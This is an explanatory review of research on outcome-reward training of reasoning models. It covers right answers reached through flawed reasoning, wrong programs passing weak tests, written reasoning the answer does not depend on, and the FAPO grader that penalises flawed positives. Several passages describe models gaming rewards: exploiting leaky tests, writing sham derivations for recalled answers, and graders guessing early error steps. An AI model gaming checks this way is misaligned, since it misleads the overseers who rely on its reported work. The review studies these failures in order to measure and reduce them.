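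After training, their outcome-trained 32-billion-parameter model still reached many right answers through flawed reasoning. The judge, Qwen3-32B, flagged 15.5 percent of the model's right answers on the 2024 AIME, 10.9 percent on the 2025 AIME, and 45.7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. People read 20 right answers from each set and found flaws in 4, 1 and 10 of them, respectively. These samples are small, but the results are roughly in line with the judge's. Without matching figures from before training, they show only that flawed reasoning survived.

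Wen and colleagues found more improvement when they repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B and tracked it over time. Their run took more than two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44 percent on the 2024 AIME, short of the 50 percent the original team reported. They classed each of the roughly 17,000 training questions as easy if the base model answered it correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and as hard otherwise. In both groups, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start of training and kept rising. CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME also improved noticeably within the first 20 training steps.

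The improvement in reasoning was limited. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all of the easy questions right almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flaws. By then most groups contained no wrong answers, so they gave GRPO little training signal. On the hard questions, the success rate rose faster than the share of correct answers reached through sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues call the improvement in reasoning "a slow and challenging process".

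One team saw the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fall and the other saw it stay level, although both trained on the same collection of problems. Their models and judges differed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already had specialized mathematical training, while Qwen2.5-32B is a general base model and may have started with more incomplete reasoning that training could remove. Nobody has yet applied both judges to the same training run, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

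### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is a more controlled test, but of verifier false positives rather than flawed positives. The two are similar in that a wrong program that passes weak tests, like a dependable shortcut in mathematics, earns the reward every time.

The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One version of the training used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and five random seeds. The study fixed its main comparisons before collecting the data, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

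With the weak tests, about 15 percent of the Qwen model's rewarded programs failed the additional tests. A review of all 2,821 such programs found that 48 percent were wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as faulty additional tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the additional tests, so all of the positive advantage in those groups went to suspect programs.

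Even so, the suspect programs' share of the rewarded programs didn't grow. It went from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of the Qwen training to 15.2 percent in the last, a change within the margin of error. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. In a follow-up, the author trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth in the share of groups where every rewarded program was suspect. This is good evidence that the share didn't grow for DeepSeek, but the Llama runs had about a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

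The models also made these errors before training. The author looked at 11 tasks on which a particular wrong output kept earning rewards. On 9 of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted-but-wrong programs as among the trained models'. Before training, the author had also measured how often each task's weak tests accepted programs that failed the additional tests. The tasks with higher rates were generally the ones where such programs later earned rewards (rank correlation 0.80). The author concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

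Training with the weak tests did little measurable damage to performance on new tasks. The model trained with the better tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the data make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. During training, however, the weak tests made the other model's success rate look 8.4 points higher.

This is evidence that wrong programs persist but their share does not grow. A theory of noisy checkers by Rad and colleagues (2026), which the study cites, predicts that wrong solutions eventually disappear if the checker accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, the same condition as Wen and colleagues' α > β. The study's author calls it an open question why the shares stayed flat instead. One reason may be that the condition uses the average acceptance rate over all wrong programs, while the wrong programs that keep earning rewards pass their tests every time.

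The result applies only partly to flawed positives in mathematics. The models were very small and the tasks short, so they had little opportunity to develop elaborate shortcuts. The main test of harm checked whether programs worked on new tasks, so it couldn't detect bad reasoning behind a correct result.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of deterioration. It defines two measures of whether models use the reasoning they write.

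The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token k and calculate the probability p_k that the model would give its final answer at that point. They compare p_k with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. CIR is the average divergence over all cut-off points. If the answer was already fixed before the reasoning began, CIR is close to zero.

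The second, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete every mention of the answer from the text, then ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the reasoning, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because reasoning can pass without containing every necessary step.

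They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with automatic checkers. Each task had 20,000 training examples, and the reward depended only on the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR was below 0.1 at the end of training, so the written reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

An extreme example is Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle. The instructions marked the place for the model's reasoning with the placeholder "reasoning process here". By the end of training, the model was copying those three words in place of any reasoning and then giving its answer.

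To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out reasoning were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. The hit-rate condition can explain this contrast, because outcome rewards don't favor rollouts that use the reasoning when skipping it works just as well.

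Reasoning did improve on some tasks. CIR and SR both rose reliably where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points, but SR fell on 63 percent of the tasks with smaller gains. Fifty points isn't a strict threshold, since both measures also improved on the hardest level of the MATH problems, where accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11 to 56 percent. CIR went from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. These problems are closer to the ones in the mathematics studies, so the result provides some support for Wen and colleagues' view.

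Whether the outcome reward strengthened useful reasoning also depended on whether the model could already produce it. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had both ended near zero and first trained the model to imitate worked solutions by a stronger model, o3-mini, without training it on the final answers. With 64 worked solutions per task, outcome training then raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. Without them, CIR ended near 0.05 and SR below 0.1. Accuracy reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of worked solutions, compared with about 30 percent without any.

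In another experiment, the team added CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, while final accuracy stayed about the same. On these tasks, a model can therefore be about as accurate without informative reasoning as with it, so rewarding accuracy alone doesn't reliably produce such reasoning.

On the tasks where the measures fell, the models relied less on their reasoning after outcome training than before. But neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. Reasoning can be vague without containing a false step, and a model can write a valid proof of an answer it has already chosen. The study therefore shows that outcome rewards can strengthen a model's tendency to answer without real reasoning, but not that they increase the share of flawed positives.

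### Right answers that the reasoning had not settled

The fourth measurement concerns lucky endings. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) took rollouts from two reasoning models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-Thinking, each with about 30 billion parameters. They kept the first 90 percent of each rollout's reasoning, had the model finish it several times, and recorded how often the new endings reached the right answer.

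For short rollouts with right answers on hard questions, only 74 percent of these continuations succeeded on average. Nearly all should have succeeded if the reasoning had already determined the answer. Conversely, many rollouts with wrong answers led to right ones when the model finished them again. Both mismatches were larger for shorter rollouts.

The figure isn't enough to support Qian and colleagues' inference that GRPO makes models learn low-quality reasoning when it rewards these short successes. If a model solves a hard question in 30 percent of its attempts, reasoning that leads to the right answer 74 percent of the time is much better than average and should receive a positive advantage. The last tenth of a solution may also contain its hardest step, so a failed continuation doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier steps were wrong.

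The finding matters more when developers also reward brevity, because an extra reward for short correct answers goes disproportionately to the rollouts most likely to be right by chance. Qian and colleagues suggest that this is why brevity rewards often reduce accuracy.

Their own method replaces each rollout's reward with the average result of eight continuations. A lucky guess then gets a lower reward than a solution that reliably leads to the right answer. If a rollout ends in a wrong answer but most of its continuations succeed, it may get a positive advantage, in which case the method trains on one of the successful continuations instead. The table shows average accuracy over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME.

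| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO, 16 rollouts (%) | GRPO, 128 rollouts (%) | Double rollouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 89.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 87.8 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 91.4 |

Using 128 ordinary rollouts per question didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come just from sampling more. Keeping 50 or 75 percent of the reasoning before the cut worked nearly as well as keeping 90 percent, but keeping 25 percent or less made the model worse than it was before training. Qian and colleagues explain that with so little reasoning left, the continuations mostly measure how hard the question is. Much of the benefit also disappeared at 99 percent, where the reasoning often already contains the answer.

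The scores are somewhat optimistic, because the team used the same AIME problems to choose the best version from each training run. Each year's AIME also has only 30 problems, so a difference of three percentage points is about one problem. On coding tasks, the method beat ordinary GRPO in three of four comparisons and was about even in the fourth.

The experiment shows that outcome rewards often go to reasoning that didn't yet reliably lead to the answer, but it doesn't show whether such reasoning becomes more common over training. Luck should largely average out over many attempts, because the average reward for guessing reflects its true hit rate. Using several continuations mainly makes the estimate of that rate more precise. But recalling the answer and writing a sham derivation for it succeeds consistently. With a hit rate of 0.90, this habit would keep nearly all of its reward even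 under double rollouts.

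## How can a generative reward model detect a flawed positive?

A grader that reads the reasoning could catch a flawed derivation by looking for the invalid step. Ding and colleagues trained such a grader, FAPO-GenRM-4B, a generative reward model with 4 billion parameters.

The grader receives the question, the reference answer and a solution divided into steps numbered from 0. It writes a critique and then outputs the number of the first step that contains an error, or −1 if it finds none. If the final answer is right, any output other than −1 marks the solution as a flawed positive.

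Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, used the same output format and explained why it stops at the first error. If a step calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, the later steps may follow the rules of algebra but start from the wrong value, so it is debatable whether they count as correct.

In one of their examples, the problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution states that cosine repeats every 360 degrees, and step 1 uses this to reduce 568 to 208. Step 2 claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at cos 28°. The correct output is 2 because step 2 is the first step with an error.

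A program would also have rejected that solution, because the right answer is 152. A flawed positive has the same final answer as the reference, so the reference answer doesn't show the grader that anything is wrong. This may be why the judge that Lu and colleagues tested caught far more flaws when it also had a full solution for comparison.

### Critiques and step scores

A discriminative PRM can do the same task without generating text. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error, and counts the solution as predicted correct if there is no such step.

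Writing a critique may help a model grade a solution, because the model can first redo a calculation, look for a counterexample or check whether a theorem's conditions hold. A PRM has to judge each step without writing out such checks.

In early work, Zheng and colleagues found that the PRMs available in 2024 did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models did better when the team simply prompted them to criticize each step.

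The PRMs' training labels may have been part of the problem. One PRM, Math-Shepherd, learned from automatic labels that rate a step by how often it leads to the right final answer. An invalid step that usually leads to the right answer therefore counts as a good one, which makes these labels particularly unsuitable for finding flawed positives.

PRMs have since improved, and a well-trained one can outperform a general model prompted to act as a critic. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, in versions with 7 and 72 billion parameters. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists the 7-billion-parameter version at 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a prompted general model about ten times its size.

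Ding and colleagues did not train a PRM on the same labels as their generative model. Their results therefore can't separate the benefit of writing a critique from the benefits of a newer base model and different training data.

### FlawedPositiveBench

To compare possible graders, Ding and colleagues assembled a test set called FlawedPositiveBench from the ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, including the flawed ones. They used three measures:

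- Precision is the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed.
- Recall is the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), which is low if either one is low.

Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who could consult reference solutions, looked for the first error in each ProcessBench solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more annotators and kept the solution only if three agreed. This removed about 30 percent of the solutions, presumably including many of the most debatable ones. A grader will probably do worse on ordinary rollouts, which include such cases, than on ProcessBench.

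ProcessBench defines its own F1 score as the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on fully correct solutions and its accuracy on solutions with errors, where the model has to identify the exact step. About three quarters of the solutions with errors have wrong final answers, so the score measures detection of flawed positives less directly than FlawedPositiveBench does. But the FlawedPositiveBench measures ignore the location of the error, so a grader can get full credit for objecting to a step other than the one with the error.

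Ding and colleagues do not report how many of the solutions in FlawedPositiveBench are flawed. ProcessBench has 1,700 solutions with right answers, and the annotators found errors in 521 of them, or 30.6 percent. The share was 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. The counts below are based on the assumption that FlawedPositiveBench includes all 1,700.

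### Graders that object too often

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model with 4 billion parameters, had a recall of 97.9 percent but a precision of 69.4 percent. At those rates, it would catch 510 of the 521 flawed solutions in a set of 1,700, but also flag about 225 of the 1,179 sound ones.

Ding and colleagues found this over-criticism in many models. The models often objected to minor or irrelevant points, such as an unsimplified fraction. Writing 6/8 instead of 3/4 doesn't make the reasoning invalid. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a similar imbalance, with a recall of 91.0 percent and a precision of 74.3 percent.

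Some models had the opposite problem and missed flaws. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct caught only 43.8 percent of them and had an F1 of 49.9. A grader that flagged every solution would have almost the same F1, 46.9, if 30.6 percent of the solutions are flawed.

The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct also provide a rough check on that percentage. If half of the benchmark's solutions were flawed, the model's precision and recall would imply that it accepts only 57 percent of sound solutions. Even if it located every error, its ProcessBench score would then be about 72, but Ding and colleagues report 77.1. An even split is therefore unlikely, although the check is approximate because the ProcessBench score is an average over four problem sets and the model may not have given the same verdicts in both tests.

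Qwen3-32B was more accurate, but Ding and colleagues considered it too slow to grade rollouts during training, so they decided to train a smaller model instead.

### Training the smaller grader

The team had Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer questions from DAPO-Math. They kept the solutions with right final answers and had Qwen3-32B look for the first error in each one three times. A solution stayed in the training set only if all three attempts gave the same result. The final set, FAPO-Critic-85K, has about 85,000 solutions.

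This filter removes labels on which Qwen3-32B is inconsistent, but it can't remove mistakes that the model makes every time. It also probably removes more flawed solutions than sound ones, because attempts that all find an error can still disagree about where it first occurs. The human annotators of ProcessBench had the same difficulty. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80 percent of the correct solutions but only 48 percent of those with errors. The training set may therefore contain relatively few subtle flaws.

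Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on this set with GRPO, sampling 16 critiques of each solution. A critique earns +1 if its verdict (flawed or sound) matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. When the critique correctly calls a solution flawed, the team subtracts a penalty for naming the wrong step:

reward = 1 − |predicted step − labelled step| / number of steps

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the first error is at step 4. A critique that names step 4 gets a reward of 1. One that names step 7 is three steps off and gets 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, while one that reports no error gets −1. If the solution has no errors, a critique gets 1 for reporting none and −1 for naming any step.

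The penalty addresses a version of the flawed-positive problem in the grader's own training. The grader chooses between only two verdicts, so it can often guess the right one without finding an error. If the reward depended only on the verdict, a lucky guess would receive the same reward as a critique that identified the mistake.

The penalty is always smaller than 1, so a right verdict with a badly wrong location still earns far more than a wrong verdict. But GRPO compares critiques of the same solution with one another, so even a small penalty can have a large effect. The table shows two possible groups of 16 critiques of the ten-step solution. In the first group, eight find no error, four name step 4 and four name step 7. In the second, eight name step 4 and eight name step 7.

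| Critique's output | Reward | Advantage in the first group | Advantage in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 (correct) | 1.0 | +1.15 | +1.00 |
| Step 7 | 0.7 | +0.83 | −1.00 |
| No error | −1.0 | −0.99 | none in group |

In the first group, training mostly teaches the model to recognize that the solution is flawed, and even the critiques that name step 7 get a positive advantage. In the second, every verdict is right and only the location differs. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns a difference of 0.3 into advantages of +1 and −1. Without the penalty, all 16 critiques would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the group. Ding and colleagues describe this shift from verdicts to locations as a benefit of the design because it requires no extra setting to adjust.

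The penalty may also reduce over-criticism slightly. With a reward of +1 or −1 for the verdict alone, reporting an error has the higher expected reward when the probability that the solution is flawed exceeds 50 percent. With the penalty, that threshold rises to 53 percent if the model misses the error's location by an average of a quarter of the solution's length.

A model can still earn reward by guessing. If it correctly calls the ten-step solution flawed and then picks a step at random, it earns 0.75 on average. It can do better by always choosing an early step, because errors in ProcessBench often occur within the first few steps. When a solution is sound, guessing that it has no error earns the full reward.

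Ding and colleagues also argue that the penalty makes training less sensitive to mistakes in the labels. That is true for mistakes about an error's location, because a label that is off by one step changes the reward for a ten-step solution by only 0.1. But if Qwen3-32B's verdict is wrong, training rewards the wrong verdict and penalizes the right one.

### How accurate is the trained grader?

Ding and colleagues chose an early version from the training run because it was already accurate and wrote shorter critiques, which matters when it has to grade every rollout. The table compares it with other models.

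| Model | F1 | ProcessBench F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 89.4 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 87.8 | 82.0 | 85.1 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 82.0 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 81.8 | 76.8 | 74.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 81.2 | 77.1 | 69.4 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.9 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 83.5 |

The trained grader raises far fewer false alarms than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model it started from, but misses more flaws. On the 1,700 solutions, false alarms would drop from about 225 to 68, and missed flaws would rise from about 11 to 45. People labeled the solutions in this test, so the grader did more than learn to reproduce Qwen3-32B's judgments.

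The trained grader also scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B, which had supplied its labels. On 1,700 solutions, it caught about 3 more flaws and raised about 15 fewer false alarms. The filter may explain this, since labels on which three attempts agree should be more reliable than a single attempt. But the gap is small enough that chance could also explain it.

FAPO-GenRM-4B leads Qwen3-32B by only 1.3 points, and scores for the same model can differ by more than that between papers. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* gives Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B a ProcessBench score of 73.5, three points higher than the one in the table. The results are good evidence that a model one eighth the size can detect flaws about as well as Qwen3-32B, but weak evidence that it is better.

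Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, has a reported precision of 89.2, recall of 84.3 and F1 of 82.0. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 86.7, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. If the precision and recall are right, a 4-billion-parameter model gets within three points of the trained grader with no special training. Letting the model think for longer might then be enough on its own to get much of the improvement over Qwen3-4B-Instruct, although it would make the model slower.

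The results table doesn't include a grader trained on verdicts alone, so it can't show how much the location penalty contributed. Ding and colleagues have released the training data, scripts and final model, which would allow others to test this.

### Why precision can fall during training

On the benchmark, 87.5 percent of the grader's flags were right, but this precision may differ during training because it depends on how many of the solutions are flawed. If very few are, even a careful grader will find few real flaws, and false alarms will make up a larger share of its flags.

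Let s be the share of right answers that are flawed, r the grader's recall, and a its false-alarm rate, the share of sound solutions that it flags. Then

precision = sr / (sr + (1 − s)a)

The false-alarm rate a follows from the model's precision and recall once we know s, the share of solutions that are flawed. In this benchmark s is 30.6 percent, and FAPO-GenRM-4B catches 476 of the 521 flawed solutions. Its precision is 87.5 percent, so it flags 544 solutions in total, including 68 of the 1,179 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 5.8 percent. If half of the benchmark were flawed, the same precision and recall would imply a rate of 13 percent.

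Suppose a model in training produces 1,000 right answers and 10 percent of them are flawed. The grader catches about 91 of the 100 flawed positives. With a false-alarm rate of 5.8 percent, it also flags about 52 of the 900 sound solutions, so its precision is 64 percent. With a rate of 13 percent, it flags about 118 sound solutions and its precision falls to 44 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of flawed positives.

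| Flawed share of right answers | Precision, false-alarm rate 5.8% | Precision, false-alarm rate 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91% | 82% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% |
| 10% | 64% | 44% |
| 5% | 45% | 27% |

Ding and colleagues found flawed shares of 20 to 40 percent before training, and at those levels most of the grader's flags should be correct. If training then makes flaws rarer, a larger share of the flags will fall on sound reasoning, even though the grader has not changed. With the lower false-alarm rate, more than half of the flagged solutions are sound once the flawed share drops below about 6 percent. The same applies to easy questions, where flaws are rare from the start.

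The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same as on the benchmark, which may not be true. The benchmark solutions are short, averaging five to nine steps depending on the problem set, and a language model had divided them into paragraphs that each contain a complete piece of reasoning. In training, the 32-billion-parameter model could write up to 20,480 tokens, and a long solution gives the grader more places to miss a flaw or raise a false alarm. Both the benchmark solutions and the grader's training data also come from Qwen and Llama models, so the benchmark shows little about how well the grader would judge the work of other models.

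The false-alarm rate could also be lower in training. On the benchmark, Qwen3-32B's precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 7 percent. Yet in one of the later tests by Ding and colleagues, it flagged only 1.7 percent of a trained model's right answers, so it must have raised far fewer false alarms there. But Gemini raised many false alarms on MATH-500 in Mang and colleagues' study, which suggests the rate could instead be higher. Measuring the grader's precision during training would require labeling both flagged and accepted rollouts from several stages of the run.

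## What happens when flagged answers earn less?

The simplest way to use a grader's flags is to score every flagged rollout as a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues tried this in a preliminary trial, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. On the 2024 AIME, their model improved more slowly at first than one trained with an ordinary outcome reward, but later scored clearly higher.

The slow start occurs because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout has the same reward, and scoring flawed positives as wrong makes such groups more common. Suppose a model solves a hard question soundly in 2 percent of its rollouts and reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in another 10 percent. With an outcome reward, about 64 percent of groups of eight contain a rewarded rollout to learn from. If flawed positives count as wrong, only about 15 percent do.

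Ding and colleagues concluded that flawed positives help a model early in training and hold it back later. They designed FAPO to reward these answers at first and penalize them afterwards.

### When a flawed positive starts to lose

FAPO subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward for a flawed positive, which is a right answer that the grader flags. A fully correct rollout earns 1, a flawed positive earns 1 − λ, and a wrong answer earns −1. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary outcome reward, and setting it to 2 gives the scoring used in the trial. The default is λ = 1, so a flawed positive earns 0. As long as λ is below 2, any right answer earns more than any wrong one, even if the grader finds no fault in the wrong one.

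The sign of a flawed positive's advantage depends on whether its reward is above or below the group's mean. With c, f and w as the shares of fully correct, flawed positive and wrong rollouts, the mean is μ = c + (1 − λ)f − w. Because 1 − f = c + w, the difference is

(1 − λ) − μ = (1 − λ)(c + w) − c + w = 2w − λ(c + w)

This is negative when λ(c + w) is larger than 2w, which is the same as

c/w > 2/λ − 1

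At λ = 1 the right-hand side is 1, so flawed positives get a negative advantage when fully correct rollouts outnumber wrong ones. The table compares the three scoring rules on two groups of eight rollouts.

| Group | λ | Fully correct | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fully correct, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | 0 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| | 1 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| | 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
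| 5 fully correct, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | 0 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| | 1 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| | 2 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

In the λ = 1 row, the group with five wrong answers has rewards of 1, 0, 0 and five −1s, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. A flawed positive therefore gets 0.5 / 0.71 = +0.71. Training still makes the flawed positive more likely, but a fully correct rollout now gets three times as much. In the group with five fully correct rollouts, the mean is +0.5 and the flawed positives get −0.71.

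The penalty also helps with habits that outcome rewards are slow to remove. In the earlier example of a model that sometimes recalls the answer and invents a derivation to fit it, an outcome reward gave recall an average advantage of +0.82, close to the +0.92 for sound reasoning. With λ = 1 and an error-free grader, the average advantages are +0.14 for recall and +1.30 for sound reasoning.

Ding and colleagues call their default "majority-guided", but fully correct rollouts don't have to be a majority of the group. The condition doesn't depend on the share of flawed positives, so in a group with two fully correct rollouts, five flawed positives and one wrong rollout, the flawed positives get −0.21 even though they are the majority.

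The change happens separately for each question, because GRPO compares only rollouts that answer the same question. In the same update, FAPO can penalize flawed positives on an easy question and reward them on a hard one. The FAPO paper describes the change as a shift from a warm-up to a refinement stage, which may be roughly true of the average question.

Another part of the theory seems mistaken. Ding and colleagues show that once c/w exceeds 4/λ − 1, which is 3 at the default λ = 1, the rewards have a larger standard deviation than under an outcome reward. They infer that fully correct and flawed rollouts then get smaller advantages, which would steady training. But the penalty also lowers the mean reward. In the group with five fully correct rollouts, c/w is 5 and the standard deviation rises from 0.66 to 0.71, yet the advantage of a fully correct rollout nearly doubles. At λ = 1, in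 every group above the threshold that contains all three kinds of rollout, the advantages of fully correct and flawed rollouts grow in size, and only those of wrong answers shrink. Ding and colleagues report that FAPO has smoother learning curves than the baseline and avoids its late drop in performance, but this argument doesn't explain those results.

### Groups with no sound solution, and groups with no wrong answer

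If a group has no fully correct rollout, c is 0 and can't exceed w, so FAPO never penalizes flawed positives on a question the model can't yet solve with sound reasoning. Ding and colleagues don't stress this consequence.

When a group contains only flawed positives and wrong answers, FAPO does exactly the same as GRPO. Suppose a group has two flawed positives and six wrong answers. An outcome reward scores them 1 and −1, while FAPO scores them 0 and −1. After normalization, both methods give the flawed positives +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. The same is true for any λ below 2, apart from a separate deduction that Ding and colleagues make for overlong rollouts.

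These groups can make up much of what a model learns from on hard questions. If 2 percent of rollouts are sound and 10 percent are flawed positives, 49 percent of groups contain a flawed positive and no sound solution, or about three quarters of the groups with any right answer. The penalty is therefore weakest on rarely solved questions, where flawed positives are most common.

Rewarding a flawed positive could bring the model closer to a sound solution if the reasoning follows the right approach and makes one slip that a later slip cancels. If the answer is a guess, though, the model learns to guess. FAPO treats both cases alike because its penalty doesn't depend on how serious the error is.

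Lowering the reward for flagged answers has the opposite effect on groups with only right answers. An outcome reward provides no signal in these groups, which become more common as a model improves. In *PAPO* (2026), a study of how to combine outcome and process rewards, the share of training samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent while Qwen2.5-7B trained on outcomes alone. That share includes groups in which every answer was wrong. With FAPO, a model can still learn from a group with six fully correct rollouts and two flawed positives, because the correct rollouts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the flawed ones −1.73.

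When every answer in a group is correct, the grader is the only source of signal, so its mistakes have a large effect. If it wrongly flags one of eight sound solutions, that solution gets an advantage of −2.65. FAPO-GenRM-4B has an estimated false-alarm rate of about 5.8 percent. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one solution in 38 percent of groups of eight sound ones. An outcome reward would give every solution in those groups an advantage of zero.

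### Results with the 32-billion-parameter model

In the main experiment, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems from DAPO-Math, once with an outcome reward and once with FAPO. The table shows both models' accuracy. AMC stands for the American Mathematics Competitions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Benchmark | Outcome reward (%) | FAPO (%) | Difference |
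|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | +3.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | +4.0 |
| AMC | 85.0 | 91.6 | +6.6 |
| MATH | 72.8 | 74.6 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 33.6 | +5.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 | +2.1 |

FAPO scored higher on all six, including the programming and science benchmarks, which are unlike the problems it trained on. These scores depend only on final answers, so the model can't have earned them by learning to exploit a grader. Ding and colleagues also plotted the scores on both AIME sets and GPQA-Diamond throughout training, rather than at one favourable moment, and FAPO was ahead at nearly every point. Still, a 3.5-point gap on the AIME is about one problem out of 30, and part of any gap measured late in training may come from the baseline's decline.

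Flawed positives also became less common. Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning behind each model's right answers, and people read 20 right answers from each model on each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Flagged by Qwen3-32B, outcome reward (%) | Flagged by Qwen3-32B, FAPO (%) | Flawed according to people, outcome reward | Flawed according to people, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5 | 7.1 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
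| AIME 2025 | 10.9 | 1.7 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7 | 42.0 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

If Qwen3-32B's verdicts are right, accuracy alone understates the improvement. When only right answers with unflagged reasoning count, the score rises from 32.9 to 39.4 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 26.3 to 32.9 percent on the 2025 AIME. Those are gains of 6.5 and 6.6 points, while final-answer accuracy rises by only 3.5 and 4.0 points.

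Qwen3-32B isn't an independent judge, though, because it labelled the solutions the grader learned from, and the grader then shaped the model. If Qwen3-32B regularly misses some kind of error, the grader probably misses it too, so FAPO could leave that error in place or even make it more common while the share of flagged answers falls. The grader did well against human labels on FlawedPositiveBench, which makes a very large blind spot less likely, but the solutions in that benchmark didn't come from a model trained against the grader.

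The human check is the better test in principle, and it found fewer flawed solutions from FAPO than from the baseline on all three benchmarks. But the sample is too small to settle much. In total, people found flaws in 15 of 60 baseline solutions and 9 of 60 FAPO solutions. A difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time if both models had the same underlying rate of flaws. Ding and colleagues also don't say whether the readers knew which model had written each solution.

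On GPQA-Diamond, the flagged share hardly changed. One reason may be that lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice questions, where Ding and colleagues also found more flawed positives. Another may be that the model trained only on mathematics, so it learned to avoid particular mathematical shortcuts instead of unsupported answers in general. Training on science questions with a grader suited to them would help distinguish between these explanations.

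### Shorter solutions

Ding and colleagues tracked rollout length during training. Both models relied on self-correction at first, according to their analysis, but FAPO's rollouts later became shorter while its accuracy kept rising. They see this as evidence that the model had moved from long sequences of mistakes and repairs to solving problems directly. The shorter rollouts also mean that FAPO's higher scores didn't come from generating more tokens, as improvements have in some other work.

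But length is only an indirect measure of self-correction, and the grader's instructions may explain much of the change. They make no exception for errors that the model later retracts, so it can lose reward even after fixing a mistake, and FAPO would then discourage self-correction directly.

Long solutions may also be penalized more often because they give the grader more opportunities for false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 5.8 percent for a typical benchmark solution and each step carries the same risk, the rate for a sound solution four times as long is 21 percent. A model could avoid some of these penalties by writing shorter solutions.

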